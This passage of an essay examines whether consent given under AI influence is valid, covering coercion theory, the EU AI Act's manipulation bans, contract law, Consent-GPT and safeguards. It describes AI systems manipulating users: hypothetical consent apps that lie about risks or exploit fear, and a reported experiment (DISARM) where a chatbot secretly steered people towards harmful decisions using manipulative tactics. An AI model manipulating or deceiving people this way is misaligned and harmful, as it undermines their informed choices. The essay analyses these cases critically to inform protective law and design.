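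As with Jane's forty messages, it matters whether Owen can turn off the requests and still use the rest of the app. If he can't, saying no only postpones the question until the next evening, and it's doubtful that his eventual yes is real consent. The app's ability to repeat itself would help Owen if he were the one asking questions. It can explain what "one in ten" means twenty times, which a busy surgeon might not do.

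### The same message to millions

A surgeon may frighten a few hundred patients a year, while an app could frighten millions. But Owen's consent isn't less valid just because other people read the same message. Blumenthal-Barby says it makes little sense to talk about the autonomy of the public, since autonomy belongs to individuals.

She discusses a scare tactic that reaches almost everyone, vivid images on cigarette packets. Officials can't sit down with every smoker, they are countering the tobacco industry's own advertising, and their job is to protect public health. She guesses that most people would endorse the images, or at least not reject them. But some certainly would reject them, and others may feel that a government agency is intimidating them. She therefore recommends testing how the public perceives such a technique before using it, and involving people in its design.

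A small influence matters more when it reaches many people. If a change of wording adds one percentage point to the share of patients who agree, a surgeon with 200 patients a year performs two more operations. An app that put the same choice to ten million people would lead to 100,000 more. Few of those people could tell that the wording had changed their decision, so individual complaints would be a poor way to discover the problem.

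Scale might affect Owen's own consent in one way. If he asks his wife and his neighbour for advice, the app may have frightened them too. His situation would then be a little more like that of the patient in Pettigrew's essay for the Blog of the APA, who had heard from everyone around her that only productive lives have value. But one app has much less influence than a whole culture, and Owen's surgeon can still tell him something different.

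### Doctors steer patients too

A defender of the app could say that this comparison makes doctors look better than they are. Doctors have biases and practised speeches, and many patients find them hard to refuse. Kusterbeck also reports a study by Aliza Olive and colleagues of 70 meetings between doctors and the families of children in intensive care. The doctors nudged the families in 63 of the meetings, most often by stressing the benefits of following a recommendation and next most often by stressing the risks of not following it. Olive warns that doctors may do this without intending to.

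This reply succeeds on consent. If a biased, practised and imposing surgeon can obtain valid consent, the same features can't invalidate consent just because an app has them. An app may even be easier to refuse. Dr Khan's plan relies on patients who don't like saying no to a doctor's face, and most people would feel less awkward about closing an app, unless they had grown attached to it.

But the reply doesn't show that the app or the doctor is behaving well. *Paternalistic persuasion* (Fleisje, 2023) distinguishes three things a doctor might do. She can recommend a treatment by giving her professional opinion, convince the patient so that he comes to want it, or persuade him to consent although he would still prefer not to have it. Fleisje argues that only persuasion in this sense is generally paternalistic. An app that aimed to get Owen's signature, whether or not he wanted the operation,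 would be as paternalistic as a surgeon who did the same.

Doctors also have reasons to push patients. Schoenborn told Kusterbeck that she sometimes wondered whether she should have tried harder when a patient she hadn't pushed did badly. A surgeon who respected Owen's wish to wait might feel the same if the aneurysm burst. This is a good reason to make sure Owen understands the danger, but not to exaggerate it.

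One advantage doctors have over a widely used app is that they differ from one another. If Owen's surgeon is too inclined to operate, a colleague may notice, but a second conversation with the same app is much less likely to reveal the app's bias.

### A surgeon who knows nothing about it

A doctor who frightens a patient into surgery usually receives the patient's consent herself. Suppose instead that a chatbot with no connection to the hospital frightens Owen into wanting an operation. His surgeon, who has never heard of the chatbot, gives him the correct figures, answers his questions and accepts his signed consent.

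If the chatbot gave him an accurate warning, it did only what the surgeon could have done herself, and she may operate. If the chatbot influenced him wrongly, it is harder to say what she may do. Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem in cases of threats, which influence people much more strongly.

In an example from *Consent Under Pressure*, a man threatens to beat up a woman unless she gives $500 to a third person, who puts the cash in his mattress. After she escapes, she asks for it back. Millum thinks the recipient should return the money, even if he knew nothing of the threat, because her consent to the transfer was invalid. The threat left her with only one reasonable option, so she didn't really make the decision herself.

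Millum thinks the recipient of invalid consent may sometimes act on it. Suppose a man will beat a woman unless she gets a tattoo, and the tattooist has no other way to protect her. If she would rather have the tattoo than the beating and asks the tattooist to go ahead, Millum thinks he may. Millum calls this a reasonable joint decision, in which the woman and the tattooist each take the other's point of view as seriously as their own.

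Kiener (2021), in *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, finds this unstable. Tattooing the woman without valid consent would wrong her, so if the tattooist doesn't wrong her, her consent must have been valid. On his view, a threat invalidates consent only if the recipient takes part in making it, exploits it, or helps it succeed. If the tattooist charged her five times his usual price, he would be exploiting the threat, and her consent to the price would be invalid, though her consent to the tattoo would still be valid. He would be helping the threat succeed if he could have ended it with a phone call and refused to make one.

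*Family coercion and valid consent*, a 1986 paper by Stephen Mallary and colleagues, takes a similar view of medicine. It holds that coercion by the doctor always invalidates consent, but that consent may be quite valid if a relative coerced the patient, and that treatment should then go ahead. Millum quotes its comparison of a husband's coercion with the pain of appendicitis. Both push the patient towards treatment, and the doctor isn't responsible for either.

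Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, likewise assumes that consent is valid in a case where a man owes money to a bodyguard he has hired. Few people would think the bodyguard must return his fee because his client acted out of fear. Bajaj and Tomlin take a position between these views and Millum's.

The chatbot hasn't threatened Owen, since it has no power to make his aneurysm burst. Kiener says he is discussing only severe threats. Still, anyone who thinks a doctor may proceed despite a husband's coercion would presumably think Owen's surgeon may proceed despite a chatbot's frightening film. Millum's stricter view would probably allow the surgery too, because Owen still had a reasonable alternative, which was to wait.

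A false belief raises a different problem, because it can change Owen's decision without pressuring him. Suppose the chatbot told him he would be dead by Christmas, and he still believes this when he signs. On the minimal view of understanding, which *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* also defends, Owen knows enough to consent. His mistake about the danger of waiting doesn't invalidate his consent unless the surgeon caused it or took advantage of it. Writers who require patients to understand the main risks would say his consent is invalid. But they could hardly blame a surgeon who had explained those risks properly and had no reason to think Owen had misunderstood.

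Her position changes if Owen mentions what the chatbot told him, because she could correct it in a minute. If she says nothing because she wants him to have the operation, she is like the tattooist who won't make the phone call, and even more like the osteopath who kept quiet about the danger to Diego's neck. She would be using the chatbot's false claim to get his agreement, so his consent should be invalid even on a view like Kiener's. If she corrects the claim and Owen still wants the operation, his consent is valid, provided he is calm enough to weigh what she has said.

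The surgeon's ignorance does much less to make Owen's consent valid when the hospital runs the chatbot or pays for its referrals. Kiener counts someone as a third party only if they don't collaborate with the person receiving consent. His tattooist works alone, but Owen is consenting to treatment by an institution, where staff in one department may know things that staff in another don't. If the hospital's own app told Owen he would be dead by Christmas, the hospital could not make his consent valid by keeping this from the surgeon.

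Millum adds that if the innocent recipient has already spent the $500 and can't easily replace it, it isn't clear that he must repay the woman. Both of them have a complaint against the man who threatened her, and someone has to work out how they should share the loss. A similar complication applies to surgery, because a surgeon can't give an operation back. If Owen learns afterwards that an unconnected chatbot exaggerated the danger, his complaint is mainly against the company that runs it. He also has a complaint against the surgeon if she had reason to suspect he had misunderstood. She could have found out by asking him what he thought would happen if he waited.

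## Can law and design protect consent given under AI influence?

A surgeon can ask patients what they think would happen if they delayed surgery, but many people make agreements through AI systems without anyone asking them a question like that. Lawmakers can ban some kinds of influence or let people undo the agreements it produces. Designers can build systems that inform people better or warn them when something is steering them.

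### What the EU bans

The European Union's AI Act bans a few practices outright, including some forms of manipulation under Article 5(1)(a). This ban has applied since 2 February 2025 to both suppliers of AI systems and organisations that use them. A system breaks the rule only if it uses at least one of the three kinds of technique in the table and meets all three conditions below them.

| Part of Article 5(1)(a) | Example | What it concerns |
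|---|---|---|
| Subliminal technique | Images that flash by too quickly to notice | Bypassing deliberation |
| Purposefully manipulative technique | Background sounds that make users anxious | Bypassing deliberation or undermining the capacity for it |
| Deceptive technique | A chatbot that imitates a relative's voice | Misdirecting deliberation |
| The technique appreciably impairs the ability to make an informed decision | A user doesn't know an option's risks | Any of these problems |
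| The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made | A user exercises without rest on a chatbot's advice | Any of these problems |
| Significant harm follows or is reasonably likely | The user has a heart attack | The outcome of the decision |

The examples follow the European Commission's February 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. These guidelines are non-binding, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, so a court could interpret the Act differently.

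The first draft of the EU AI Act's ban covered only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques. Without that change, the ban would have hardly applied to chatbots, which mostly influence people through words they read and understand.

According to the European Commission, the ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques may apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, because a system can pick up such techniques from its training data. The ban doesn't apply if the manipulation was incidental and the supplier took suitable precautions. The Commission makes a similar exception for hallucinations, but only for systems neither intended for nor used in sensitive areas such as health. A hospital would therefore struggle to rely on this exception if its app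 invented the claim that sterilisation is easy to reverse.

The condition about impairment is broader than a test of decision-making capacity. The European Commission says an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the system might affect one's behaviour. If the app lied to Jane about reversal, it impaired her ability to make an informed decision, even though she was calm and could have passed any test of capacity. The condition would probably cover the hypnotised Jane too, because the Commission includes influence that people notice but cannot resist.

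Forty true arguments in one evening are harder to classify. They could leave Jane too tired to decide well, but they are neither subliminal nor deceptive, so they would have to count as a manipulative technique. That seems more plausible if the hospital had timed them to exploit her tiredness.

The ban differs most clearly from the ethics of consent in requiring significant harm. The persuasive bookshop chatbot changed many people's choices, but an unwanted ebook is not a significant harm. The European Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It falls outside the ban because any discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. But people can be helped without their consent, and the Commission gives no indication that the smokers agreed to subliminal influence. Elsewhere the Commission says that such techniques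 may be used in psychological treatment if the patient explicitly consents, which is a better rule.

If an app manipulated Jane into an unwanted sterilisation, the harm would almost certainly meet the European Commission's threshold for significant harm, since irreversible harm typically does.

### People who are easier to influence

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban again requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not an impaired ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission explains that these people may already be less able to protect themselves. The ban therefore concerns taking advantage of a weakened capacity to deliberate, whether or not the system weakened it. One example is a system that targets older people with unnecessary insurance because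 some have reduced cognitive capacity.

Martin's attachment to his AI companion would not by itself bring him under Article 5(1)(b), because loneliness doesn't count as a social or economic situation. Article 5(1)(a) might still protect him. According to the European Commission, that ban covers, for example, a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and so risks suicidal behaviour, but not one that is merely appealing and engaging. A manipulative message that keeps someone from leaving for a minute probably does too little harm to be banned, unless such messages are frequent enough for the harm to add up.

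### Judging a practice instead of a person

Under Article 5(1)(a), the authorities usually ask whether a technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average person in the group it affects. They can also look at particular individuals, for instance when a system tailors its messages. They can act before the effect occurs if there is good reason to think it likely.

This approach suits the evidence that experiments produce. A surgeon can't tell which patients' choices depended on his wording. But if a hospital's records showed that a misleading message raised the signing rate, a regulator could act against the message without knowing whose choices it changed or deciding whether any particular patient's consent was valid.

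The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. National authorities enforce the ban, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. But a fine doesn't settle whether Jane's surgeon had permission to operate or whether Martin can get his money back, and Article 5 doesn't mention the validity of agreements.

EU consumer law covers some influence that the AI Act leaves out, because consumer law does not require significant harm. The European Commission notes that under this law even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. That could apply to the bookshop chatbot's unenthusiastic descriptions of unsponsored books.

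### Undoing an agreement

In English contract law, someone who makes a contract because of the other side's false statement of fact can usually set it aside for misrepresentation, even if the other side believed the statement. If a shop's chatbot invented an award for a book, the shop could not save the sale just by proving that nobody meant to lie. But sellers generally have no duty to praise their other goods, so a buyer would have a weaker complaint if the chatbot had given four better books too little praise.

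Undue influence is a separate ground for setting a contract aside, and it covers some abuses of trust that involve no lie. If one person trusts another and then agrees to something that calls for an explanation, such as signing over her savings, a court may presume that the trusted person abused that trust. The other side can rebut this by showing that she decided freely, often because she had independent advice. Suppose the company behind an AI companion sold a devoted user an expensive pension plan. The doctrine seems to fit this case, but a court would have to decide whether trusting a piece of software counts as trusting the company that runs it.

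Neither doctrine fits a pre-ticked box or a book's position on the screen, which involve no false statement or relationship of trust. The legal scholar Stefano Faraoni has proposed a form of invalidity between void and voidable for contracts produced by computational manipulation. A void contract never has legal effect, while a voidable one stands until the wronged person sets it aside.

Both existing forms of invalidity would work badly here. If the contract were voidable, the customer would have to realise that something had influenced her, but few of the ebook readers noticed any bias. If it were void, she might lose a purchase she was happy with, and the company might escape a deal it had come to regret. A rule in between could, for instance, let a court raise the defect on its own initiative but uphold the contract if the customer wanted to keep it.

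Under such a rule, a court would still need evidence that the manipulation had led to the particular contract. Even if a chatbot changed many buyers' choices, any one buyer might have picked the same book anyway. It would be fairer to make the company prove that the buyer would have done so, since it has the records. That would work reasonably well for subscriptions and loans, but a court cannot undo an operation.

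### When the AI system asks for consent

The Consent-GPT proposal would have software do much of the work of obtaining consent for surgery. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* describes one version with four stages:

1. A doctor discusses the patient's goals and values with her and introduces the app.
2. The patient talks to the app whenever she likes, for as long as she needs.
3. The app writes a report of her questions and concerns, including any signs that she hasn't understood, lacks capacity or is under pressure.
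4. The doctor reads the report, discusses whatever is still unclear and confirms her consent.

The arrangement would replace consent discussions that often fall short. According to *Is Consent-GPT valid?* (2025), doctors commonly ask for consent on the morning of surgery, and 49% of 550 British surgeons in one survey finished the discussion within ten minutes. British law requires doctors to discuss the risks that matter to the particular patient, which is hard to do in ten minutes with someone about to have surgery.

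The study tested what the public would think of the proposal. Its 376 British participants read about Robin, who needs an operation to remove a diseased gallbladder. Everyone read the same conversation about the operation, but some were told that Robin was talking with the surgeon, others with a junior doctor, and others with Consent-GPT. In every case the surgeon checked the consent before operating.

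| | Surgeon | Junior doctor | Consent-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agreed that consent was valid | 86.3% | 88.5% | 62.8% |
| Somewhat agreed that consent was valid | 11.3% | 7.6% | 24.8% |
| Would be satisfied with the process | 96.8% | 93.1% | 59.5% |
| Support for suing over a complication Robin was told about (0–100) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Support for suing over a complication Robin was not told about (0–100) | 75 | 71 | 81 |

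Median support for suing rose by more than 60 points when nobody had mentioned the complication, regardless of who talked with Robin. Participants evidently cared much more about what Robin was told than about who said it.

Most people accepted the app's version as valid, but fewer did so strongly, and more than a third would not have been satisfied with it. The two versions weren't quite comparable, because Robin had two weeks' access to the app at home but only ten minutes with a doctor in hospital on the morning of the operation. The extra time should have favoured the app, so the preference for a human may be even stronger than it appears.

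However, public opinion can't settle whether consent is valid. One participant said that consent given to an AI system felt "less meaningful". That is a reason to offer patients a human, but it doesn't identify any condition of consent that Robin's consent failed to meet. The conversation was also informative and not designed to persuade, and nobody was asked about an app that hurried Robin or played down the risks.

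### A support for autonomy or a reason to stop?

The best case for these systems starts from the argument in Wilkinson and Levy's *Scaffolding informed consent* (2024) that nobody decides entirely alone. In many couples, one partner remembers the birthdays and the other remembers the bills, and people rely on others for their values in a similar way. Someone may know that she cares about equality without knowing exactly what it requires, and she works this out partly by listening to people she trusts. Wilkinson and Levy call this "scaffolded" autonomy. On their view, a patient needs protection only from undesired influence, because doctors who shield her from everyone else's opinions may make it harder for her to express her own values.

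*Empowering Patient Autonomy* extends this argument to language models. An app could help Jane work out what she means when she says she values her independence, and whether the operation or the implant would give her more of it. It could turn medical language into something she can show her sister. She could also ask it questions she thinks are too trivial for a busy surgeon, such as whether she'll be able to lift her youngest child the next day.

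Even people who reject the theory of scaffolded autonomy can see the value of this help. But an app that helps Jane make her values more precise could also change them. If she says she wants independence, the app could suggest that independence means never having to think about contraception again, and the operation would then seem to follow from her own values.

Asking whether the influence is undesired may not expose the problem, because an influence can make a person want it. The Jane who had spent six months with a gaslighting app wanted its advice. Wilkinson and Levy reply to worries about dependence in general by pointing out that people stay alert to whether a source is competent and well disposed towards them. That reasonably describes how people treat their friends and relatives, but it is less reassuring about chatbots, because people rarely notice when chatbots steer them for commercial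 purposes.

The legal scholar Jennifer Bard has called for a moratorium on AI in research consent. A moratorium is easier to defend in research than in treatment, because an operation is supposed to help the patient who agrees to it, whereas a research volunteer may take a risk mainly for the benefit of others. Researchers also need to fill places in their studies, and a persuasive app would recruit more effectively than a doctor in a white coat. Waiting would usually do volunteers little harm, because human researchers could go on asking for consent as they do now.

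Human researchers also explain studies badly, and a complete moratorium on consent apps would make it hard to find out whether the apps do better. Early trials of AI in medical consent have mostly measured feasibility and whether users liked it. One study that *Is Consent-GPT valid?* cites found that patients completed the process 11 days sooner, but this doesn't show that they understood more or felt free to refuse. A narrower moratorium would forbid the apps until there were results, except in tests on low-risk studies where a person goes over the same information afterwards.

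### Simulated empathy

People also disagree about whether software that asks for consent to surgery should sound as if it cares. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* cites research in which people often rated language models' answers to patients as more empathetic than doctors' answers, without knowing who wrote them. But one of the paper's participants thought a doctor in the room might have noticed from body language that Robin, the patient, had more to ask.

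In a conversation about surgery, empathy makes a patient comfortable enough to admit that she is frightened or confused, and it helps the doctor notice when she doesn't admit it. Kind wording from an app can also make her comfortable, and perhaps do it well, since there is nobody to feel embarrassed in front of. But the app can't detect fear or confusion she doesn't admit unless she types something that reveals it.

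The app's sympathy could become part of the case for the operation. If Jane writes that she is scared and the app replies that many patients feel this way and asks what worries her most, the kindness helps her deliberate. If it replies that it understands and that she will feel much better once she has signed, it uses her fear to get her signature. A designer could allow sympathetic wording in answers to questions and keep it out of any message that asks for a decision.

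### Warning people while it happens

Software could also tell people that an AI system is manipulating them. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface called DISARM to do this, which they describe in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. In their experiment, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on subjects such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions, and could use 17 manipulative tactics.

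About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others saw a notice after the chatbot's third reply, warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked each manipulative reply as applying emotional, cognitive or social pressure. These participants could click to see the manipulative phrase, how it might be affecting them and what hidden aim it might serve.

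Everyone rated a belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Without DISARM, people moved an average of 15.3 points towards the view the chatbot was pushing. With DISARM, they moved 3.3 points and rated their trust in the chatbot's intentions at 3.5 out of 7 instead of 5.0. DISARM made less difference to whether they planned to act on the chatbot's advice.

This effect is far larger than that of the warning and "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop, perhaps partly because the warnings implied different things. A sponsored book can still be good, but advice from something with a harmful hidden aim is hardly worth having. DISARM also combined warnings, explanations and a running summary, and Smith and colleagues can't tell which of them produced the effect.

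The interface read the chatbot's own plan for each reply, an advantage that a real interface would lack. When Smith and colleagues had a language model identify the tactics from the conversation alone, its answers barely agreed with those of two human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other. A company could give a warning system access to its chatbot's plans, but one that wanted to manipulate its customers probably wouldn't.

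The experiment also measured beliefs after one conversation, and participants did not have to agree to anything. Even with the warnings on screen, they offered no resistance in 40.5% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. Smith and colleagues worry that such an interface could make it seem safe to keep talking to a manipulative system when leaving would be best.

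### Why a warning may not be enough

A warning works best against misdirected deliberation, because a person who reasons from a false or one-sided claim can stop relying on it once she learns of the problem. Jane could have done this with the claim about reversal.

Influence that bypasses deliberation doesn't depend on what the person being influenced believes about it. Knowing about framing effects doesn't make a patient immune to them, and a shopper who knows that stores list sponsored books first may still find that the top one looks best. A warning could prompt the patient to ask for the death rate as well as the survival rate, or the shopper to read the list from the bottom. But someone who knows only that she is being influenced can't tell how much to correct for it, and she could easily correct too much.

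A warning also requires deliberation from people whose capacity to deliberate is weakened. It gives a panicking patient another alarming message and an exhausted patient more text to read. If using the app has led Jane to distrust her own judgement, she may ask the app whether the warning is right.

DISARM's success leaves open whether a warning can undo an unconscious effect. It tagged emotional pressure among other kinds of influence, but its warnings also told people that the chatbot had a hidden aim, which is a good reason to discount its advice however it was influencing them. To find out, researchers would have to test a warning on an influence such as position or mood, without giving people any new reason to distrust the advice.

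### Matching the safeguard to the defect

Other safeguards also help with some defects in consent and do little for the rest.

| Safeguard | What it could cure | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Missing facts and hidden interests | Unconscious influence, panic, exhaustion |
| Waiting period | Panic and exhaustion | Uncorrected lies, lasting self-doubt |
| Second adviser | False or one-sided material, some self-doubt | Errors that both advisers share |
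| Check of understanding | False beliefs about the decision | Influence that leaves understanding intact |
| Separating the adviser from whoever benefits | A motive to manipulate | Honest mistakes |

Disclosure is the cheapest safeguard and the easiest to do badly. Smith and colleagues cite research in which people who learned of an adviser's bias sometimes felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. Jane would learn very little from a notice that an app "may contain promotional content". She needs to know, before she decides, that the clinic pays for each patient the app sends.

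A waiting period would help if Jane had accepted in a panic, as long as the app stopped its requests during the wait and the clinic then asked her again and treated silence as a no. It would not help if she had accepted because of a lie, since she would still believe the lie a week later.

A second adviser can supply what the first one left out, as independent advice does in cases of undue influence. Someone who has known Jane for years might also convince her that her memory is fine. But a second chatbot running on the same model may just repeat the first one's mistakes.

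Checks of understanding work if someone asks open questions. Jane could simply say yes to "Do you understand that this is permanent?", but her answer to "What would happen if you changed your mind?" would show that she thinks surgeons can easily reverse the operation. The last stage of the Consent-GPT proposal depends on a doctor having the time and curiosity to ask such questions instead of trusting the app's report. The hypnotised Jane would answer even these correctly, so for influences that bypass deliberation, it is better to remove the cause, by leaving every box unticked by default and giving figures for both survival and death.

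Separating the adviser from whoever benefits is the only one of these safeguards that acts before the conversation begins. A hospital that earns money from operations could use an app that another body runs and pays for. If that is impractical, the hospital can at least change the measure of success used to choose the app's messages. The app could keep the messages after which most patients can correctly describe both the operation and the alternative, instead of those that produce the most signatures. It would then not be tuned to get patients to agree.
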